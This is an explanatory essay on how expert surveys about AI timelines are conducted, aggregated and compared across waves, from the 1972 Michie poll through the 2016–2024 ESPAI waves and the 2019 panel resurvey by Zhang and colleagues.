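# How expert surveys on AI age, and how successive survey waves can be combined

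## How a survey forecast is made and how it ages

In expert surveys on artificial intelligence, researchers estimate when machines will reach stated abilities and how good or bad the consequences could be. One example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its respondents have published papers in leading AI conferences and journals. Newspapers, campaigners and other researchers usually quote the result as a single year or a number of years, often long after the answers came in.

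Suppose that in October 2023 a researcher answers the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the survey's wording, HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They should consider feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science continues without major disruption. The researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. These invented figures are a little later than the medians of 5, 20 and 50 years that Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found among the people who answered in this form in 2023.

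### Two questions and two formats

Other participants are asked almost the same question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it.

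Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, and they list some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without disruption. People who get the FAOL question first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. Considering these hard cases may lead them to give a later final date. Some may picture physical labor when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may think about adoption, despite the instruction not to.

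In the fixed-probabilities format, the questionnaire supplies the probabilities and respondents supply the years, as in the answer "10% within 10 years, 50% within 25, 90% within 60". In the fixed-years format, the questionnaire supplies the years and respondents supply the probabilities. For HLMI, the years are 10, 20 and 40. The 40 should have been 50, but an earlier wave used 40 by mistake and the team kept it for consistency. AI Impacts randomly assigns each participant to one format for the whole survey.

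Both formats sample a curve, called a cumulative distribution function, that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each future year. A perfectly consistent person would give the same curve in either format, but respondents are far from consistent. In the 2023 wave, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years and the fixed-years group after 34. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in earlier waves. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which yields more accurate forecasts.

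### From three answers to one year

Three points do not tell anyone what the researcher thinks about 2040. Since the first wave the ESPAI teams have filled in the rest with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% at the time of the survey, climb, and flatten out toward 100%. Two numbers pick out one member of the family: a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, the latter in years. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

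F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. The computer then looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared misses as small as possible:

(F(10) − 0.10)² + (F(25) − 0.50)² + (F(60) − 0.90)².

For this researcher, the best fit has *k* of about 2.3 and *θ* of about 13 years. The curve gives 12% at 10 years, 48% at 25 and 92% at 60. It misses all three answers slightly because, as Adamczewski points out, a curve with two parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three. It reaches 50% after nearly 26 years, in the middle of 2049, while the researcher had said 25 years, which is October 2048.

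Suppose there are two more invented respondents, each with a gamma curve (*k* = 2 for both). The early respondent's curve reaches 50% after 8 years, and the late respondent's after 100. The method then takes the mean of the three probabilities for every future year.

| Years after the survey | Early respondent | The researcher | Late respondent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 12% | 1% | 25% |
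| 25 | 97% | 48% | 7% | 51% |
| 50 | 100% | 86% | 21% | 69% |

The mean curve is the aggregate forecast. It crosses 50% about 24 and a half years after the survey, in spring 2048, so the headline is "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2048", a date that none of the three respondents gave. In the actual 2023 wave, the same procedure applied to 1,714 answers produced 2047, though other defensible ways of processing them produce other years.

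Averaging probabilities instead of dates limits the effect of extreme answers. If the late respondent's curve reached 50% after 1,000 years instead of 100, the point where the averaged curve reaches 50% would move from 24.5 years to about 27. The mean of the three 50% dates would rise from about 45 years to about 345. Some real participants write "never" or "infinity". The 2023 team entered these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the size of that number made no difference to its analysis.

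A published chart of the aggregate forecast usually has a narrow band around the curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, calculated its band by redrawing respondents at random from the sample 10,000 times and recomputing the average each time. The band therefore shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view. It doesn't show how much respondents disagree, and the table above shows that they disagree widely.

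### Fielded, published, quoted

Every survey result has a fielding date, when respondents answered, a publication date, when the results came out, and a quotation date, when somebody repeats them. In the first ESPAI wave, people answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016, and the paper appeared in May 2017. The 2023 wave was published faster, with answers collected from 11 to 24 October 2023 and a paper in January 2024. For the latest wave, respondents answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, about 21 months later, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account.

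Old forecasts continue to be cited while newer survey answers await publication. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April 2026, gives 2047 as the 50% date for HLMI and correctly attributes it to a 2023 survey. No later ESPAI figure had been published, but the 2023 answers were two and a half years old, and newer ones had gone unpublished for sixteen months.

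A forecast ages between these dates because readers miscount the years, respondents learn, and questions become outdated. Each of these needs its own correction.

### Counting from the wrong year

The researcher's "within 25 years" means by October 2048. A reader who counts from the date of reading would get 2049 in January 2024 and 2051 in October 2026, though the researcher's forecast hasn't changed.

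The abstract of the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues makes it easy to count from the wrong year. It puts the 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks "in 45 years" without giving a starting year, although it gives calendar years for single tasks such as translation. The 45 years end in 2061 if counted from 2016, when the survey was conducted, but in 2071 if counted from 2026.

Converting between calendar years and numbers of years can also make a forecast seem earlier than it was. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* covered the 2023 wave under a headline that put the 50% chance "in 20 years". The aggregate forecast was for 2047, about 24 years after the survey, but a reader who took the headline literally in 2024 would have arrived at 2044. The article also put the 10% chance, forecast for 2027, "just three years" away, which is right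 counting from 2024 but not from 2023, when respondents answered. Some respondents also confused the two formats, typing a calendar year such as 2033 when they should have entered 10, so the team subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000.

A forecast for "within ten years" is clearer when reported with both the calendar year and the survey's fielding date. Comparing waves takes a little more work, because "within ten years" meant by 2026 in the first wave and by 2033 in the third. Adamczewski gives this as one reason for fitting a whole curve to each wave, which lets an analyst read off the forecast for the same calendar year from every wave.

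### New evidence since the answers

Even when the years are counted correctly, the researcher might give a different answer today. In the simplest case, the researcher is asked again in October 2026 and has learned nothing in three years except that HLMI has not arrived. Their fitted curve gave only about a 1% probability of arrival by then. Ruling that out moves the 50% point by about three months, from the middle of 2049 to the autumn, while the remaining wait is nearly three years shorter. For distant milestones, then, the passage of time alone barely changes a forecast that gives a calendar year.

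News can change a forecast a great deal. If three years of new systems have surprised the researcher, they might now say 10% within 4 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 40, which puts their 50% date at October 2038. October 2048 was correctly calculated from their earlier answer, but it is ten years later than their current 50% date.

Readers cannot correct an old forecast for later changes in experts' views, because they cannot infer the size or direction of those changes from the time elapsed. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the aggregate date moved earlier for 21 of 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11. A survey's age is a reason to suspect that views have changed, but finding out how they changed requires a new survey.

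### Questions that events overtake

ESPAI participants also forecast when narrower milestones will be reached, and those dates can pass. In 2016 the 50% point for a machine that could win the World Series of Poker was 3.6 years away, or about the start of 2020. For beating the best humans at new levels of the video game Angry Birds it was 3 years, or the middle of 2019, and for writing readable code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list it was 8.2 years, or the summer of 2024. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the October 2023 questionnaire, whether or not they themselves judged it achieved.

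Suppose six of ten participants think that machines already play poker that well and enter 0 years. The other four read the question more strictly, perhaps as requiring a machine that sits at a real table, and enter 5. The plain average is 2 years, or October 2025. Compared with the 2016 answer, the milestone seems to have moved almost six years later, even though most of the group believes it has already happened. The standard method cannot express that belief, because every gamma curve starts at 0% at the time of the survey.

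The survey's definition of feasibility adds to the confusion. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Two well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether a milestone has passed, even if no machine has performed the task in public. Removing tasks that look finished would leave the harder ones, so the average over the list would no longer be comparable with that of an earlier wave.

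Even unchanged wording can shift in meaning. One task is to prove theorems "publishable in top mathematics journals today", and "today" meant 2016 for some respondents and 2023 for others. Elsewhere, the team made small edits to keep the wording current. In the 2016 description of the Atari task, the team wrote that certain games "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, a game-playing method of the time. By 2023, it had changed this to "initially posed problems".

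### Changed minds or different people

Whether repeating a survey question reveals a change in views depends partly on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the organizers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted ESPAI question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper lists several likely reasons for the difference: the more than two years between the surveys, during which AI advanced considerably, a self-selected audience, a different population, an added qualifier in the question, and answer bands in place of free numbers. Because the surveys differed in so many ways, nobody can tell how much of the difference in answers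 is due to time.

A repeated cross-section removes most of these differences. The organizers keep the same questions and type of respondent but draw a new sample for each wave. ESPAI works this way. Its 2016 wave went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015, its 2023 wave to people who had published at any of six venues in 2022, and its December 2024 wave to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Researchers answer each wave once, and the organizers don't go back to them for an update.

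A composition effect occurs when a survey's average forecast changes because the mix of respondents changed, even if nobody changed their mind. In 2016 the aggregate forecast for HLMI was 30 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America. With equal numbers from each group, a plain average (a simplification of the full method) would be 52 years. If the next wave had 60% from the Asian group and 40% from the North American group, with everyone's views unchanged, the average would be just under 48. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but would not remove the spurious four-year shift.

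Organizers can check for some of this. When ESPAI expanded from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the original two with the full sample and found very similar opinions where they checked. Slower changes in who publishes are harder to catch. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the December 2024 wave think staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in it, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples.

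A panel asks the same people the same questions more than once, which avoids the composition effect as long as its members stay. It also shows changes that averages hide. Suppose one researcher's forecast goes from 10 years to 20 while a colleague's goes from 20 to 10. Their average is 15 years both times, so two cross-sections that happened to include both researchers would show no change. A panel links each person's answers, so it would show that both forecasts had moved by 10 years in opposite directions.

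Panels also have drawbacks. Members drop out, and those who leave may not think like those who stay. A panel recruited in 2016 also contains nobody who entered the field afterward, so ten years later it shows how one group of researchers has revised its views, while a fresh sample shows what the current field believes. A survey can combine the two approaches. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) drew a new sample of machine-learning researchers and also went back to people who had answered in 2016.

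## From the first polls to the 2016 survey

The polls before 2016 were one-shot surveys, meaning that respondents were never asked to update their answers. Each team also chose its own respondents and wording, so the polls have little in common besides their subject.

### Small polls, 1972 to 2011

The earliest known poll on human-level AI dates from 1972. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in *Nature* the next year and gave few details. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote his description of the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe them instead as participants in a lecture series at University College London. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the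 poll himself.

Respondents estimated the number of years until "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The results were 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50. Müller and Bostrom print these as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are more likely head counts, with five people not answering. On either reading the median answer is 50 years, or 2022, although respondents gave a single estimate, not the date by which they thought the probability would reach 50%. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet proved wrong, which does not fit early AI researchers' reputation for overoptimism.

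In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since AI's founding workshop there. Participants voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 went to "more than 50 years" and 50 to "never".

Three years later Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got very different results from 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). These conferences attract researchers who want the field to return to its original goal of general, human-like ability. Respondents filled in a paper form that was not anonymous, and nobody recorded the response rate. According to Müller and Bostrom, respondents put the 50% date at 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge cannot tell the machine from a person) and 2045 for research worthy of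 a Nobel Prize. Eighteen of the 21 also answered follow-up questions by email, which told the team more about their reasoning. In a 2011 poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 35 respondents at another specialist conference gave a median 50% date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied group. They introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

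Between November 2012 and May 2013, the pair approached four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of whom doubted claims of easy progress; participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. They also asked how likely it was that superintelligence, meaning machines far better than every human in most professions, would exist within 30 years of HLMI.

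| Group | Answered | Median 50% date for HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's median, while the medians of the other three groups were 8 to 10 years later. AGI researchers had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the replies, so the 2040 figure mostly reflects the group with the strongest reason to expect an early date, not AI experts in general. The unweighted average of the four group medians is 2047.

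The 170 may also overstate the number of people, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each. They left the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% date out of the medians. Skeptics may have been less likely to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to rule it out. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they should have said what "most professions" meant, since it could refer to most kinds of job or to the jobs most people do.

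### Walsh's update

Müller and Bostrom hoped that somebody would repeat their exact questionnaire. The closest early attempt was by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who ran a survey between 20 January and 5 February 2017 and reported it in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). He wanted to update and enlarge the older poll. He objected that only 29 of its 170 respondents were leading experts and that AGI researchers might be inclined to predict early dates.

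He kept the definition of HLMI and the three probabilities but changed most other things. His experts were 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 roboticists. For comparison, he also surveyed 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program who followed a link to the survey. Instead of naming any year, respondents chose among six dates between 2025 and 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Before the HLMI questions, they judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades.

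The median 50% date in Walsh's survey was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, more than twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, although Walsh had thought that recent advances in deep learning might bring the forecasts forward. The readers' median was 2039. Walsh had also predicted that experts outside AGI would be more cautious, and the results fit that. The difference in populations does not explain the whole gap, because the most-cited authors in the 2013 survey, the group most like Walsh's, had said 2050. The other 11 years could come from the new answer options, the occupation questions, the remaining differences between the groups or a real change of view, and the survey cannot separate these.

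### The 2016 survey

By then Grace and colleagues had already run the first ESPAI wave, in May and June 2016. They surveyed a defined population, all authors at the 2015 meetings of the leading machine-learning conferences NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, instead of polling people at specialist gatherings. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, they offered payment, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and didn't mention its topic in the invitation.

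The team compared respondents with 399 people who had not replied. The regional mix was similar, but respondents had fewer citations and had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. Neither trait predicted when a person expected HLMI, so these differences probably had little effect on the result. The comparison can't show whether some people didn't reply because of their opinions.

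Grace and colleagues based their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on Müller and Bostrom's but required machines to perform every task rather than most professions, partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey that included some of the same people, gives the 50% date from the 2016 survey as 2058. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138 (rounded to 120 years in the abstract). Respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks and expected machines to achieve 20 of them within ten years.

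Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI. The median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. Müller and Bostrom reported 18% for their own worst category, but the difference does not establish that concern fell sharply, because their figure is a mean, which a few high answers can pull up. It also varied by group, from 6% in the Greek association to 24% among the AGI researchers.

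### Why the dates do not form a trend

| Fielded | Who answered | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 (median single estimate) |
| 2009 | 21 AGI conference participants | Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
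| 2017 | 200 AI conference authors | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |

The dates in the last column get about 40 years later from top to bottom, but this is not evidence that experts pushed the date back, because the respondents and the milestone change from almost every row to the next.

Forecasts can depend on which conference a survey samples. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to people at two mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI meeting. The conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on all the forecasts, and people at the human-level AI conference expected earlier dates. If one team had polled the specialists one year and another team had polled the mainstream researchers a few years later, the difference would have looked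 as if experts had become more cautious.

In the same survey, respondents put a 50% chance on AI systems being able, within 25 years, to do 90% of the tasks that people are paid for. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years. The stricter milestone doubled the predicted time, even though the same people answered both questions. The step from "most professions" to "every task" is at least as large, and Grace and colleagues expected their stricter definition to produce later dates than earlier polls, other things being equal.

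The answer format also changed. Earlier polls that asked for probabilities used only the fixed-probabilities format, whereas the 2061 figure averages it with the fixed-years format, which yields later dates. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) therefore treats the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format as the fairer comparison with earlier surveys, which had ranged from 2035 to 2050. That median was 40 years, which AI Impacts gives as 2057, although 40 years from 2016 is 2056. Even with the same format, the surveys still differ in definition and population.

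Similar dates can also mislead. Grace and colleagues compared their 2057 with Walsh's 2061 and 2065 and concluded that their result held up outside machine learning. They called his question almost identical to theirs, but Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which they describe in the same paper as less demanding than their own. If stricter definitions lead to later dates, the two groups actually disagree, and the machine-learning researchers would be the more optimistic, since they gave a similar date for a harder milestone.

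### Two questions, one milestone

Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned respondents to different versions of their questions, so differences between the groups could not be due to who answered. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave it only a 30% chance within 40 years. In a regression that also accounted for region, seniority, citations and gender, the fixed-probabilities format shortened HLMI forecasts by about 29%, an effect that only just met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044).

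The difference between HLMI and FAOL was much larger. Part of it comes from the method, because respondents in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, so everything after that is extrapolated from the fitted curves. But the gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curves are fitted.

| Milestone | Median years to a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
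| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 100 | 0% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

Different groups of respondents answered the last row. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the HLMI group read a definition and went straight to the forecast, while the FAOL group had to forecast dates for all the occupations in the table before reaching the final question.

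AI Impacts attributed the gap to these preceding questions. The order of the answers fits this explanation, since somebody who has just given 100 years for the hardest job they can think of cannot consistently give 40 for all jobs together. The median for FAOL stayed close to the figure for the question before it. The survey did not prompt the HLMI group to think of a hard case. As a result, the HLMI group expected machines to do everything in 40 years, while the FAOL group expected it to take 50 years to automate AI research alone.

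That comparison also fits a different explanation. The later dates had already appeared at the fourth occupation, before anyone read the words "full automation of labor", so perhaps people judge occupations to be harder than tasks. A LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, suggests that respondents picture a task as narrow and well specified, but a job as including vaguer responsibilities. It adds that the HLMI group first saw four fairly easy example tasks, which could have made "every task" seem less demanding. The example tasks can't explain the 2016 gap, since the printout puts HLMI on the first page of the questionnaire and the examples on the fifth.

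Walsh's survey also provides weak evidence on this question. His AI experts worked through 70 occupations before dating HLMI, and they gave a later date than the most-cited authors who had been asked about the same definition without such a list. His non-expert readers also worked through the list and still gave a date of 2039, but nobody asked comparable readers without it, so their early date does not count against the explanation.

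A direct test would give a random half of the FAOL group the final question on its own. If their dates moved toward those for HLMI, the preceding questions would explain the gap, and if they stayed near 90 years, the wording would explain it. The 2016 printout contains no such version. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the team kept all its question variants and almost all the wording in later waves so that it could measure change over time. The gap reappeared in those waves, but their results could not separate the two explanations.

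## 2019: asking the 2016 respondents again

The polls up to 2017 show what different groups believed at different times, but not whether anyone changed their mind. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again, along with a fresh sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the fresh sample's 50% date was almost the same as the one from 2016, while the date from people who answered both times was 14 years later than their 2016 date.

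### Two samples, two definitions

For the panel, the team wrote to all 352 people who answered in 2016. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and the team could match forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 49 of them to their own 2016 forecasts. For the new cross-section, the team contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that the 2016 survey drew on. It received 524 replies (20%), but 214 of these people skipped the forecasting questions and another 14 gave impossible or unreadable answers. Of the remaining 296, 289 answered the main question.

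Most answers came in between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error left questions out of some questionnaires, and the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020, so part of the "2019" data was collected a few months later. The paper appeared in June 2022, two days before AI Impacts started collecting answers for its next wave.

The panel got the 2016 definition again. The new cross-section got a different one, for "human-level" machine intelligence.

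| | Panel ("high-level") | New cross-section ("human-level") |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| How well | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Assumes that science continues without major disruption | Yes | No |
| Years in the fixed-years format | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20, 50 |

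Most of these changes make the milestone easier to reach, which should make the forecast date earlier. The effect could be large, as the 90% and 99% questions in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed. Leaving out the assumption about science has the opposite effect, because respondents can now allow for wars or a collapse in funding.

### A shift of 2 years and a shift of 14

Zhang and colleagues also combined the answers differently. Like the 2016 team, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but they then took the median shape and median scale across respondents and used those two medians to draw a single curve. They preferred this to averaging probabilities because extreme answers affect it less and earlier research suggested that it is more accurate. Their paper therefore gives a 50% date of 2058 for the 2016 answers, while the original paper gave 2061.

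| Chance that the milestone has arrived | All 2016 respondents | New cross-section, 2019 | Panel, 2016 answers | Panel, 2019 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% | 2106 | 2107 | 2105 | 2134 |

Zhang and colleagues checked both shifts with randomization tests, which shuffle the answers between the two survey years many times and count how often the shuffled curves lie at least as far apart as the real ones. For the cross-sections this happened in about 60% of shuffles, so the two-year shift is well within what chance would produce. For the panel it happened in about 10%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The team concludes that forecasts were stable, which is fair for the cross-sections but too strong for the panel, because with 49 people a real shift of 14 years could easily fail such a test. They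 suggest following larger groups for longer to see whether the effect is real.

The two comparisons also cover different people. The cross-sections compare researchers who published in 2015 with those who published in 2018, while the panel leaves out everyone who entered the field in between. If these newcomers expected earlier dates than the 2016 group, the field's average could have stayed the same while the 2016 group's forecasts moved later. But the looser definition could equally have hidden a move toward later dates across the whole field. The two explanations can't be separated, because the new sample was given only the new definition and the panel only the old one.

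Among those who replied in 2019, 14% had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave much earlier dates in 2016, so their lower reply rate should make the panel's dates later. The effect was small. The panel's 2016 date was 2062, compared with 2058 for all respondents, and that difference accounts for about 4 of the 16 years between 2060 and 2076.

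Selection of this kind cannot explain the move from 2062 to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both answers. Selection could still matter if people who had become more cautious about AI were also more willing to answer again, and a table of demographics would not show this.

### Whether the date slides forward

Perhaps people keep a number of years in mind, such as "about 40 years", and repeat it whenever asked. Their predicted date would then move one year later with each passing year, without any new thinking about AI. The two surveys were 3.35 years apart on average, so the panel's date should have moved from 2062 to about 2065, but it moved much further. The new cross-section's date of 2060 is close to the 2061 that this hypothesis predicts, but it came from different people answering a different question, so it can't show what any one person kept in mind.

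The matched answers allow a better test. Each panel member got the same question format both times: 27 were given fixed probabilities and 22 fixed years. If the hypothesis is right, their 2019 answers should equal their 2016 answers. If they instead kept to a calendar date, the number of years should have fallen by about three, and the chance of HLMI within a given number of years should have risen. The third column below gives the values expected if they kept to a calendar date, interpolated linearly between the 2016 answers where necessary.

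| Question | 2016 answer | Expected in 2019 if the calendar date stayed the same | 2019 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance (median of 27 people) | 17 | 14 | 20 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 47 | 44 | 40 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 97 | 94 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (mean of 22 people) | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| Chance within 20 years | 21% | 25% | 11% |
| Chance within 40 years | 42% | More than 42% | 25% |

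Among the 27 people who gave years, a test on the paired answers found no consistent change (p = 0.86). The hypothesis predicts this, but the result supports it only weakly, because the two predictions differ by just three years and individual answers varied too widely for a sample of 27 to distinguish between them. The median for a 50% chance fell by seven years, more than a fixed date would require, while the medians for 10% and 90% rose by three.

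The answers of the 22 people who gave probabilities contradict the hypothesis. Their probabilities should have stayed the same but fell by about 40% or more, which means that their forecasts for HLMI moved later by more than the time that had passed. The paired test gives p = 0.026. Zhang and colleagues ran this test once for each format, and a standard correction for two tests (Holm's) would require a value below 0.025, so this result narrowly misses the corrected threshold.

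Overall, the matched answers do not support the sliding horizon. They do not support a fixed calendar date either.

They do suggest where the panel's 14 years came from. In the fixed-years format, respondents give probabilities rather than dates, and everything after 40 years comes from the fitted curve. For a person who gave this group's median answers in 2016, which were 2%, 10% and 22%, the best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after roughly 85 years. With the 2019 medians of 1%, 4% and 10%, it reaches 50% after roughly 155 years, some 70 years later. Nearly half of the panel answered in this format.

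### One person's two answers

The paper reports the 27 people who gave years for HLMI only as a group, but their averages still show how far one person's answer can move. Their mean answer for a 90% chance fell from 11,315 years in 2016 to 625 in 2019, so at least one person must have cut their answer by more than 10,600 years. For a 50% chance the mean fell from 453 years to 125, so at least one person cut theirs by 328 years or more. Someone who made a very large cut may not have changed their opinion much, since 100,000 years and 1,000 years can both mean "practically never". But any method that uses the numbers as given will count the change as an enormous revision.

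Each respondent also estimated when three narrower milestones would be reached. The panel was so small that some milestones had only one respondent per format, so for those the tables show one person's answers from 2016 and 2019. The table below gives the three such cases in the fixed-probabilities format, and they may come from fewer than three people.

| Milestone | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, 2016 | The same, 2019 |
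|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 100, 200, 300 | 2, 5, 10 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 20, 50, 100 | 20, 70, 120 |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into the right classes | 1, 5, 10 | 5, 10, 20 |

The Putnam answer fell from two centuries to five years. The other two moved later by more than the time that had passed, and the number of years given for sorting pictures at least doubled. Two people's answers do look like a sliding horizon. In 2016 they expected a 50% chance of machines beating professional testers at all Atari games after 2 and 3 years, and in 2019 they expected it after 2 and 4 years.

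In the fixed-years format, the person who forecast translation in 2016 gave chances of 20%, 40% and 80% for 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019, asked about 1, 5 and 10 years, the same person gave 20%, 40% and 60%. Their chance for 10 years had tripled, so they may have become far more optimistic. They may also have entered a comfortable rising series without paying much attention to the years above the boxes. Six of the seven single respondents in this format gave a higher chance for 10 years in 2019 than in 2016, but the order of the boxes could also explain this, since 10 years was the first box in 2016 and the last in 2019.

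With so few answers, the aggregate dates are meaningless. Only two panel members answered the question about sorting unfamiliar objects, and the median-parameters method moved its 50% date from 2037 to 2404. Averaging the probabilities instead moved it only from 2032 to 2033.

Views on whether HLMI would be good or bad were steadier, at least on average. Respondents again divided 100% among five outcomes, which the team scored from −2 for "extremely bad" to 2 for "extremely good". The 68 people who answered this question in both years averaged 0.48 in 2016, and their average changed by less than 0.01 in 2019.

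### What survives the change of wording

Katja Grace and Zach Stein-Perlman objected in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that Zhang and colleagues had changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Much of the 2019 data was therefore not directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 surveys, especially because small differences in framing had already produced large differences in answers.

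Markus Anderljung, one of Zhang's co-authors, commented on Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a forum post announcing the new wave. He pointed out that the people who returned from 2016 had received exactly the same questions on HLMI and the milestones. Stein-Perlman agreed that the matched-panel data were comparable but maintained that some of the other responses might not be.

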